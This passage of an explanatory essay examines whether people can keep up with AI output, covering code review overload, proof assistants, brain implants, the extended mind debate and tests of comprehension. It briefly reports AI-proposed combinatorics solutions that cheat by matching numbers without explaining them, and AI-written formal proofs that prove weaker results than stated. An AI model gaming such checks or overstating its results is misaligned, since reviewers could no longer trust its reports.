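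Once the tool is fast, making it faster barely shortens the task, and giving it more of the work helps much more. If the person's part of a ten-hour task shrank from an hour to six minutes, the tool's share of the work, p, would rise from 0.9 to 0.99, and the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times.

The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with faster machines take on larger problems instead of solving the same ones. Someone who still spends one hour setting up and reading, and lets a computer a thousand times faster run for the other nine, gets through what used to be 9,000 hours of arithmetic. His argument holds when the result stays the same size however much work goes into it, as with a weather map, but not when the amount to read grows with the amount of work, as with program code and proofs.

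The Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has 616,000 lines. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 1,700 hours, or 43 weeks of 40 hours, however quickly the AI agents wrote it. Understanding a line of formal mathematics probably takes far longer than ten seconds.

### When output doubles and reading does not

Many programmers ran into this limit once AI systems began to write much of their code. At most software companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the product.

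He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the changes were longer. Some of this rise was company-wide and may have had other causes. He's team compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI use was associated with about 1.46 times the output.

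The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by having people read a smaller share of the code:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
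| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took longer than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

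The share of changes that somebody later had to undo did not rise, perhaps because the AI reviewers did a good job or because the human reviews had never caught much. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because they studied only one company, which put no limit on spending on AI tools, and its developers chose how much to use them.

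People in open-source projects often skip the reading altogether. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that nobody except the author reviewed or commented on 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI. Changes from contributors with little previous involvement in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. But when AI agents submitted pull requests on their own, projects closed only 1.3% of them without a review or comment.

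Developers also use AI to help with the reading. In the November survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results did not support the idea that this clears the backlog, and interviews suggested that people turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to read. Of the developers surveyed, 89% also checked whether AI-written review comments were valid, which added to their reading.

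### Ways to read less

People have long used summaries to convey more through a limited channel. Xie and Alanwar describe the research paper as a summary that turns a branching search into a single story and drops the failed experiments and most of the practical detail. They report a test in which researchers replaced papers with packages that kept the whole record. Correct answers to questions about the work rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, so the papers had left out a good deal that mattered.

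A summary works when the summariser expected the reader's question. It works less well for someone looking for a mistake, because the mistake may be in a detail the summariser left out as too dull.

A picture can show readers all the data without requiring them to take in much. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small data sets with almost identical averages, spreads and correlations. When plotted, one is an ordinary scatter, another is a smooth curve, the third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical column with one point outside it. Readers can tell the plots apart at a glance.

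Displays work because vision handles the whole image at once. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second. The viewer still thinks about only a few bits, such as "this one is a curve", but those bits come from all of the data. This works only if somebody has chosen a display that shows the pattern and the pattern is simple enough to see, which was not the case for the graphs of five interacting variables in Halford's experiment.

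Proof assistants save far more reading than either. If the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it came to 1,000 of the 616,000 lines, a person could read them in under three hours at ten seconds a line and let the software check the rest. In Amdahl's law, this moves nearly all the checking into p, the share of the work that the tool speeds up.

The work left to people then becomes the bottleneck. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) describes how agents took a couple of nights to write formal versions of an entire bachelor's thesis and part of a research paper, which nobody had yet checked in detail. Some of the formal proofs in OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-written manuscripts also appear to prove weaker results than those stated in the papers. Cosme Llópez concludes that if every result needs human approval,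 people become the bottleneck, and if none does, a research group cannot trust its results. Terence Tao makes the related point that AI has sped up the production of proofs much more than their "digestion", the work of understanding what they show and why it matters.

Another option is to divide the reading among a thousand people, who could each read their 616 lines in under two hours. This would work well for finding mistakes within a single line, but many mistakes lie in how two distant parts fit together, as the programmers in Ought's relay discovered. To catch those, the readers would have to tell one another what they had found, and a thousand people form 499,500 pairs. Large organisations avoid most of these conversations by having some people summarise for others, which brings back the problem with summaries.

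### Brain–computer interfaces

The remaining option is to speed up the exchange itself. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has complained that communicating through one's fingers is "just too slow" and wants a faster connection between brains and computers.

So far brain-computer interfaces are slower than an able-bodied person's hands or voice, though even a slow one greatly helps someone who can neither speak nor move. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another that decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, half the speed of the typist they use for comparison. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first volunteer could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, against about 10 for its own engineers with a mouse. Devices that need no surgery are much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click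 Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, people managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with Brainfingers and about 5 to 6 with a mouse.

Adding electrodes should make implants more accurate, but it may not help healthy people communicate much faster. Jiang distinguishes how much an interface records, how much a computer can decode from the recording, and how much of that the person means to express. An implant might pick up a word that its user is reading silently, or has thought of and decided not to say. The user therefore has to choose and confirm what is sent, at the speed of deliberate thought. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get past this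 limit.

Jiang is more cautious, because every existing measurement comes from people using ordinary bodies. The brain might produce plans or meanings faster than hands and voices can express them, but nobody has measured this.

Anyone who wants to read 616,000 lines needs faster input rather than faster output, and attempts to speed up input have a poor record. After decades of work on implants that stimulate the eye directly, all the blind patients who received them remain legally blind, according to Zheng and Meister. Their estimate also suggests that even a perfect implant of this kind would not help people read faster, because healthy eyes already deliver text much faster than a reader can make sense of it.

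## Whether a notebook or a computer can be part of a mind

Some philosophers think a person's notes can be part of their mind, just as their memories are, even though looking something up in notes is slower than remembering it and seems to bring in information from outside. The best-known argument for this view is in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998).

Philosophers now use the name "extended mind thesis" for the claim that things like notebooks and computers can be part of a mind. The thesis doesn't directly address the mind's limits, but if paper can be part of a mind, it may seem to follow that people can enlarge their minds indefinitely by using more paper.

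### Turning pieces in Tetris

Clark and Chalmers start from the video game Tetris, in which shapes made of four squares fall down the screen one at a time. The player can move each piece sideways or rotate it in quarter turns, and tries to fit the pieces together into full rows. Kirsh and Maglio recorded players' keystrokes to find out what the turns were for (*On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, 1994).

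A player who decided where a piece should go before moving it would turn it only as often as necessary. A shape with four different orientations arrives in a random one, so it would need 1.5 turns on average, but players turned such pieces more often. Sometimes they turned a piece before all of it had come into view, which could reveal its shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. They were more likely to do this when they could not yet tell from the screen which shape it was.

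The extra turns make sense if they help the player to think. A quarter turn on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to choose the button. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head. Their estimate is rough, because it comes from a pilot test of three players, and a second turn in the head may be quicker than the first. But the difference is large, and turning pieces on the screen also saves memory, because a player who did it all mentally would have to remember the turned piece, the gap it might fit, the position of that gap and the parts already tried. Kirsh and Maglio call an action "epistemic" if its main purpose is to make thinking quicker, more reliable or less demanding of memory.

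Clark and Chalmers then compare three people who have to decide whether a shape fits a socket:

1. The first turns the shape in her head.
2. The second can press a button to turn it on the screen.
3. The third has a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does.

Most people would accept that the third person is thinking when she uses the implant. The second person's computer does the same job outside her head. We cannot use that difference to show that only the implant is part of its user's thinking, because whether thinking stops at the skull is what is in dispute. Clark and Chalmers therefore propose that if something in the world does a job we would readily call part of thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of thinking. This rule is known as the parity principle.

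The parity principle implies that pressing the button and using the implant are either both thinking or both not, but it doesn't settle which. Someone who is sure that pressing a button isn't thinking could therefore conclude that using the implant isn't either, and that it only seemed to be because the implant was in the head.

People can also easily be separated from a computer, whereas they take their brains everywhere. Clark and Chalmers reply that what matters is whether the tool is there when needed. An engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt can count on it. Brains, too, stop working properly for a while when people are asleep or drunk.

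### Otto and Inga

The Tetris example concerns a process, but Clark and Chalmers argue that a belief can also be partly outside the head. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too.

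In Clark and Chalmers's example, Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. They say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. They also describe a Twin Otto, who has the same brain as Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so on their view the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are the same.

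If we said that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, every explanation of what he does would need an extra step about the notebook. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook a clear case:

1. It is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
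2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, is necessary, because people may also pick up beliefs without noticing. There is also no sharp boundary between what counts as a belief and what doesn't. The case for saying that someone believes what is in their diary is weaker if they often answer "I don't know" without opening it. Clark and Chalmers do not claim that conscious experience extends outside the head, and say that it may depend only on the brain.

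### Connected to a mind, or part of it

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 2001 that something can be connected to a mind without being part of it. They gave the example of an air conditioner, which needs a compressor and other parts to work, although the liquid evaporates only inside its coil. Likewise, a brain might depend on a notebook while all the thinking happens in the brain. They later made the same point with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician.

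Clark replied that nobody believes the pencil thinks. A single brain cell doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet brain cells are part of what does the thinking. Connection to a thinker was also never meant to be enough to make an object part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers say that if Otto had looked in a guidebook just once, we would be much less likely to credit him with a belief.

Adams and Aizawa also say that thinking involves representations with a meaning of their own, whereas ink means something only because people have agreed on how to read it. Clark replies that even if some parts of a thinking process must have meaning of their own, not every part must. The argument is hard to settle because philosophers don't agree on how brain states come to mean anything.

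### Otto and the telephone directory

Robert Rupert accepts nearly everything that Clark and Chalmers say about how much people rely on tools. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he argues that a more modest view explains the same facts. On this view, which he calls embedded cognition, thinking depends heavily on things outside the body but does not extend into them. Suppose you want to speak to your best friend, who is the only other person in the room. You can find him by looking for something that moves, without a detailed mental picture of the room. The room makes the task easier, but nobody would call it part of your mind.

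Having to study tools to understand thinking does not make the tools part of thinking. Rupert compares this with history. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, one has to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

His best-known argument is about telephone numbers. In 2004 anyone with a phone could call directory assistance and ask an operator for a listed number. An operator was always available and easy to reach, and people trusted the answer. The first three conditions therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that Otto already believes the correct number of everyone in the directory, including people he has never heard of. They would also put most of the internet in the mind of anyone with a connection.

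The fourth condition rules this out, since Otto has never accepted those numbers, or most of what is on the internet. But it creates a different problem for Clark and Chalmers, because conscious acceptance happens in the head. This gives the head a special status, and it seems more natural to say that Otto uses his notebook than that the notebook is part of him. Rupert concedes that a defender can accept this special status, because the thesis requires only that some parts of a mind are outside the body. But he thinks the special status leaves little reason to prefer the thesis to embedded cognition.

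In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. A person with a phone today comes much closer to meeting the first two conditions, so the case for excluding the internet depends more on the other two, trust and earlier acceptance. Clark and Chalmers were least sure of the fourth condition, earlier acceptance.

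Rupert's other main objection is that notebooks and human memory are too different to belong to one scientific category. For example, after changing their phone number, people often find that the old one keeps coming to mind instead of the new one. Nothing like this happens in a notebook where the old number is crossed out. He argues that a definition of memory wide enough to cover both would explain very little.

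Clark and Chalmers can reply that such differences are shallow, because in both cases the information is there when needed and guides what the person does. If somebody's brain never mixed up old and new numbers, we would say she had a good memory. Which category is better depends on the question. Rupert's distinction is needed to predict mistakes in recall, but not to predict which street Otto will walk to.

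### Tools that do what brains do badly

Much of this debate is about whether a notebook is similar enough to a memory. Clark has also argued that tools are useful because they work differently from brains. Paper can hold the number 376 unchanged for as long as anyone needs it, which a brain does badly, but it can't recognise digits or remember that 7 × 8 is 56, as a brain can. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark's description of the inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

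This argument partly answers Rupert, because it gives us reason to expect notebooks to differ from memory. It shows that a brain and a notebook together can do things the brain can't do alone. But Rupert's embedded view allows for that too, so something more is needed to show that the combination is a mind rather than a person with a good tool.

Richard Menary focuses on learned practices. A child who learns long multiplication learns to manipulate marks on a page, following shared rules that a teacher enforces. Once she has mastered them, moving the marks about is how she multiplies, not a record of multiplication she has already done in her head. Many people solve x + 5 = 8 the same way, by moving the 5 across the equals sign. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) groups Menary with John Sutton among the "second wave" of extended mind theorists, who hold that thinking emerges from the interaction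 between person and tool and would not be the same without the tool.

Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that children's brains develop to fit the tools they learn with. If so, a practised user and her notation are much more closely tied than a person and a book on a shelf. A critic can still say that the practice is a skill located in the brain. If a tool becomes part of someone's thinking through practice, as Menary argues, then buying the tool isn't enough, and the time needed to practise limits how many tools a person can add.

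### From an extended mind to an unlimited one

The argument from the extended mind thesis to unlimited capacity would go like this:

1. A tool that plays the right role is part of its user's mind.
2. People can always add more paper, storage and computing power.
3. Therefore a person's mind has no fixed capacity.

The second step is true of tools in general. But even if the first step is also correct, the argument requires more tools *that play the right role*, and the conditions for playing that role become harder to meet as a store grows.

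Otto can find an address in a notebook in a few seconds, but he could spend days looking for it in a warehouse full of unsorted notebooks. Clark and Chalmers discuss a similar case, a woman whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They say she still has her beliefs if she can get at them, but that we might hesitate to say so if she had to struggle and often failed. A good search program would let Otto find the address even in a large store, provided he knew to search. Information that nobody thinks to look up when it matters, like the papers on fish oil before Swanson, fails the first condition.

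Under the fourth condition, everything in the store must have passed through Otto's conscious mind once. This limits the size of the store, however good the search program is. If he read for eight hours a day for fifty years, he would get through less than 1% of a full two-terabyte drive. If he had to copy everything out by hand, he would get through less than a tenth of that.

Dropping the fourth condition, as Clark and Chalmers were half inclined to do, would allow an unlimited mind, but it would also bring back the problem of the telephone directory. A person could then "believe" every entry on the drive without having seen any of them, and their beliefs would no longer tell us much about what they can work out or understand.

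Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it, but nobody should automatically trust a vast store that no one has checked. A user who stops to check each entry no longer meets the third condition, which requires automatic trust.

Even if a store of any size could be part of a mind, that would not make the whole mind unlimited. A shop with only one till doesn't serve customers any faster when it gets a bigger warehouse. On the extended mind thesis, a notebook adds to what Otto has stored, much as a better long-term memory would, but he still has to bring a few items at a time into working memory to relate them to one another.

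Halford's participants could not relate five variables even with the graphs in front of them. If we counted the graphs as part of their minds while they looked at them, their answers would be just as bad, and we would have to say that their extended minds had the same limit. Moving the boundary of the mind changes which system we say has the limit, but not what a person can do with the graphs.

For the same reason, people can be far more capable with tools even if the extended mind thesis is false. A crane operator can lift ten tonnes without the crane being part of his arm. Someone who multiplies 47 by 68 on paper gets the right answer with less to remember, whether Rupert or Clark is right about where the thinking happened. The practical case for protecting people's tools doesn't depend on the thesis either. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI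 system only supports its user's reasoning, cutting off access to it needs a justification in proportion to what the user loses.

A person can also have an extended mind and be no more capable than anyone else. Otto's notebook lets him do what Inga does without one, and Twin Otto goes to the wrong street because the address in his notebook is wrong.

The thesis does matter for who gets credit. Somebody might object to Deutsch that the computer, not the person, did the long calculation. If the computer is part of the person's mind, the person gets credit for whatever the two can do together, although whether that includes understanding the result is a separate question. But the person is then also responsible for the combined system's limits, such as how long a calculation takes and how little of it anyone can follow.

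### When the tool proposes the thought

Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, whereas generative AI systems, such as chatbots that produce text or pictures on request, supply things their users have never thought of. Evan Risko, a psychologist who studies cognitive offloading, told TIME (2026) that offloading to AI is starting to "creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

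Clark sees more continuity. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is part of human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that freely incorporate resources outside the body, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits of judgement about which thinking to hand over, so that offloading strengthens the user's own mind instead of weakening it. He has also worried about reliance, telling New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading" and that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services go down.

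A chatbot fits the original four conditions badly. It can always be at hand and easy to use, but its user has not accepted its answers beforehand, because they did not exist until the user asked. The most gullible users best meet the third condition, which is to trust the answers automatically. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), such trust is the main way teams of people and AI systems go wrong, so someone who uses a chatbot well is consulting it rather than extending their mind with it.

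One response is to change the conditions for counting a tool as part of a mind. In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed "AI extenders", which the user does not have to trust automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adopts the idea and lists the risks that make an extender different from a notebook. The user's own ability may decline, and the user may come to depend on the system or be manipulated by it. Another response is to introduce a new term, as *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) does. It places writing and drawing with generative AI between what a person intends and what a tool extends, and discusses whether the work is still authentically the person's own.

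An idea can come from outside a person and still be part of her mind. Clark and Chalmers allowed that other people could be part of someone's mind. They thought that one partner in a very close couple might hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about which dishes she likes. But the customer would recognise those beliefs as her own. When a chatbot suggests an argument its user has never considered, the user does not yet have a belief about it that the chatbot could have stored.

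What the user does next therefore matters more than where the suggestion came from. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, describe an Inga who has a good memory but looks up the museum's address in a notebook anyway. They see no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's because she could have managed without it. Paper likewise still counts as part of a calculation when someone uses it to multiply 777 by 999 but could have done so in their head. But if Inga looked at the notebook and then went by her memory, the notebook would not be part of her belief.

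By the same reasoning, an AI suggestion that a user reads and rejects is not part of what they think. If they understand it, test it against what they know and adopt it, it becomes theirs, much as a friend's suggestion would. The hard case is someone who pastes the suggestion into an essay without weighing it. *Doom Researching* distinguishes augmentation, as when a researcher gets AI to find a reference but keeps the judgement for herself, from substitution, as when AI decides which questions matter and what to conclude. On that distinction, the person who pasted the suggestion has substituted AI for their own thinking, even if the suggestion is excellent.

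Weighing suggestions takes time, so the number that a person can make their own in a day depends mainly on the person.

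## Using a correct result and comprehending it

A phone calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals, including a correction for the curvature of space-time. Few people who follow its directions could explain that correction, but they still reach their destinations. Mathematicians who cite a computer-checked theorem may similarly rely on a proof they could not explain. Some philosophers go further and argue that humans are incapable of grasping some true answers.

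### Mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky calls such questions "mysteries". He argues that people do science with a particular set of mental abilities, which, like any product of evolution, must have limits. Jerry Fodor argued in 1983, without relying on evolution, that every finite thinking system has built-in structure that restricts the thoughts it can have, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".

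Colin McGinn thinks that people understand a thing by breaking it into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. In his view, nobody can explain in this way how brain cells produce consciousness. He believes a natural explanation exists, but that the human mind is not built to understand it.

Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis reply to all three in *The end of science?* (2020), saying that the pessimists confuse two problems. People have representational access to something if they have an accurate theory of it, even if no one finds the theory intuitive. They have imaginative understanding if they also grasp the theory intuitively.

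Nobody can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but it is easy to count its parts. Dragging a square at right angles to its plane makes a cube, and dragging a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The tesseract has all the parts of the cube at the start and all the parts of its copy at the end. Each corner of the cube also traces out an edge as it moves, each edge a square and each square a cube.

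| Shape | Corners | Edges | Squares | Cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Tesseract | 16 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

Moving a cube along a fourth dimension produces a tesseract. The tesseract has 32 edges because the cube's 12 edges count once at the start of the move and once at the end, and its 8 corners trace out 8 more. Someone who follows this can explain why the number is 32, recognize a misprint in a book that gives 30, and work out that the five-dimensional equivalent has 80. That person comprehends the result even without being able to picture the shape, so failing to form a mental picture is weak evidence that a subject is beyond us.

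Quantum mechanics is a harder case. In one common experiment, half-silvered mirrors give a particle of light two routes to the same detector. If somebody blocks either route, the detector catches a quarter of the particles. With both routes open one would expect it to catch half, but it can catch all of them or none, depending on the exact lengths of the routes. The theory gives each route a number called an amplitude, adds the amplitudes, and squares the total to get the probability. Amplitudes of ½ and ½ add up to 1, while ½ and −½ add up to 0. (In general amplitudes are complex numbers, which allows everything in between.)

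Anyone can do this sum, but it is hard to say what an amplitude of −½ is. The physicist Richard Feynman said he could safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics. Boudry and his co-authors accept that physicists do not try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state, but they point out that trained physicists have intuitions about it. An expert often senses that an answer is wrong before checking it, while a beginner can only trust the mathematics. Physicists develop these intuitions through comparisons, such as treating a quantum state as a wave, and each comparison can become the basis for another. Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system. The solar system had itself seemed absurd until Newton compared a planet to a cannonball fired from a mountain fast enough never to land.

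*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn's argument relies on two meanings of "understanding". McGinn concludes that the correct theory of consciousness is out of reach, based on the confusion people feel when they think about the subject. Physicists felt confused about quantum mechanics too, but they have a theory that makes extremely accurate predictions.

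This answers McGinn well, but it is a weaker reply to Rees than Deutsch needs, because an accurate theory that nobody can explain would be an example of what Rees meant.

### A swamp or a wall

Boudry and colleagues also object that the pessimists talk about an unaided brain. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or predict the climate with a bare brain and senses, but people do both with instruments and computers. Other people help too. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle found with a huge accelerator, but a large group understands it collectively. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "distributed comprehension".

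If there is a limit, they expect progress to get slower and take more resources without ever having to stop. This fits the history of science better than a sudden halt does, but it is less reassuring for one person with one lifetime. Suppose the first theory takes five years to learn and each new one takes twice as long as the one before. Each theory is possible to learn, but the first four would take 75 years and the fifth another 80, so nobody would finish the fifth.

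Groups can get further with difficult subjects by dividing the work, as physicists did with the Higgs boson. But as Ought's relay showed, some members have to know several parts well enough to put them together. Boudry and colleagues admit that there may one day be theories that only a few people can grasp, and eventually theories that nobody can.

### Who has to prove what

They then try to shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that people will never solve a problem. That person should show that no possible combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would bring a solution any closer. McGinn would have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two do not fit, even though he considers consciousness unknowable.

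They show how easily such predictions fail by imagining alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens report that people will never understand curved space-time, because human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. Human brains have hardly changed since, and people now understand it.

The demand is fair to McGinn, who made a confident prediction about one problem when research on it had barely begun. Fodor claims only that some thoughts are beyond us, and a lamp controlled by many switches supports him, because the pattern of settings that light it usually has no short description. With forty switches, nearly every pattern takes about a trillion bits to describe. An ordinary laptop can store that many, but a person reading day and night for a hundred years at 20 bits a second, the rate for ordinary reading, would get through about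 6% of them. With the laptop, a person could correctly predict whether the lamp is on for every setting, but could never comprehend the pattern.

Boudry and colleagues could correctly reply that there is nothing to comprehend in such a lamp, because its behaviour has no reason beyond the list. The dispute is then about whether the things people want to understand, such as brains, have explanations short enough for a person to learn. Neither side can prove its answer beforehand, and, as in the history of mathematics, past successes are not a fair sample.

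Optimists also bear the burden of proof. Deutsch says that people can understand everything that has an explanation, a claim as sweeping as McGinn's "never". Boudry and colleagues more cautiously conclude that pessimism is premature, and they call it hubris to assume that people will one day comprehend every theory.

### Who understands when a person uses a tool

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the shapes against the rules and passes out other shapes, and his answers read like a native speaker's. He was arguing that a computer does not understand language merely by running a program. His room is also an extreme case of a person using a tool he does not understand.

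Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know a word of Chinese. Defenders of the critics' view answered that his head might then contain two unconnected sets of abilities, one for English and one for Chinese.

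Even if the system as a whole understands, the man in the room cannot tell whether he has just passed out a joke or a weather report. Similarly, mathematicians and their computers may together understand a proof of 17 million lines, but that does not help a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem holds.

Adam Toon defends a more attractive version in *Where is the understanding?* (2015), building on the extended mind thesis to argue that understanding often spans brain, body and world. A chemist might be able to explain how a molecule reacts only while she turns a plastic model of it in her hands. She knows what the balls and sticks stand for, decides which way to turn them and can say what she sees. It seems wrong to say that she does not understand the molecule just because she needs the model. Searle in his room can do none of this, because he does not know what any of the symbols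 stand for.

In *External representations and scientific understanding* (2015), Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski focus more on what people can do with understanding than on where it is located. They hold that understanding something means being able to draw correct inferences about it, and above all to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. An economist who changes the tax rate in a model and follows the effects can answer more such questions, so on this view the model has increased her understanding.

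Their account allows understanding to come in degrees, which fits the swamp. But a person with a perfect simulator could type in any "what if" question and read out the right answer without knowing why it was right. If reading the answer counted as understanding, everyone with the simulator would understand everything in it equally well. The account therefore needs the restriction already built into comprehension, which lets the person use paper, models and notes but not run the tool again.

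### Testing for comprehension

People are poor judges of what they understand. In a series of experiments, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how these work. After trying, people gave themselves lower ratings. A test of comprehension therefore has to ask for more than people's own sense that they understand.

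The product of four consecutive whole numbers, plus 1, is always a square. For example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25, which is 5². To prove this, let the numbers be n, n + 1, n + 2 and n + 3. The product of the outer two is n² + 3n, and the product of the inner two is n² + 3n + 2. If p is the outer product, the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1, which equals (p + 1)².

A student could learn these lines by heart. Three kinds of question would show whether the student comprehends them:

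- *Why does it hold?* The inner product is always exactly 2 more than the outer one, whatever n is, and adding 1 to p(p + 2) completes a square.
- *What if the numbers went up in twos?* The inner product is then 8 more than the outer one, so we must add 4², or 16, instead of 1. For 1, 3, 5 and 7 this gives 105 + 16 = 121, which is 11².
- *Where is the mistake?* Someone claims that adding 1 works for any evenly spaced numbers. But 105 + 1 is 106, which is not a square.

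In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) asked 16 computer science students questions like these about this theorem and others. Each student studied one set of proofs with a chatbot beside the text, and another set with a tool that links each line to a version in Lean. That tool lets readers enter their own numbers, see every step worked out with those numbers, and trace which earlier steps a line relies on. The students then answered without either tool, averaging 2.59 out of 3 for correctness after using the linked proofs and 1.67 after using the chatbot. One student who had used the chatbot made the mistake above, saying that the theorem generalises as long as there is "+1 in the end".

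Both groups did about equally well at putting the scrambled lines of a proof back in order, so this test seems to measure memory for a proof more than comprehension of it. The study was small and the proofs were simple. But the software used formal proofs to help people follow an argument, and these were the same kind of proofs that nobody reads in the big AI results.

The question "why" can be hard to test even for experts. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 open problems that ask for an explanation of a pattern of numbers. One solved example concerns staircase paths across a three-by-three grid that never go below the diagonal. There are five such paths, and a formula from algebra splits them into groups of one, two, one and one. The explanation is that the formula groups the paths by the number of whole squares between each path and the diagonal.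 One path has no squares, two have one, one has two and one has three.

A program that simply assigned the five paths to groups of the right sizes would match the formula but explain nothing. Cainelli and colleagues call this cheating. They note that a Lean proof could certify that the numbers always match, but a mathematician would still have to judge whether the rule explains them. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21 of the problems. The team considers 10 of these genuine, and at least 4 relied on some form of cheating.

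### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

When John Roycroft studied the computer's table for two bishops against a knight, he had only a list of best moves to learn from. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried instead to extract ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

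AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut's team looked for directions in this space of numbers that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if it contained something absent from human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples and then play better. They regard a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they judge that someone has found one if that person can teach it and it helps the learner solve a problem.

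They then showed positions that illustrate the surviving concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with the rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters first looked for the best plan themselves, then saw AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

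Four players are too few to tell how large the effect is, and some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The filter also favoured concepts that are easy to teach, so we can't tell from the study how much of what AlphaZero has learned is beyond people. The study does show that a machine can find an idea that centuries of chess players had missed, and that people can then use it without the machine. But the four players were already among the best in the world, and a beginner would probably have seen the queen move backwards without understanding why.

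### The unit distance conjecture

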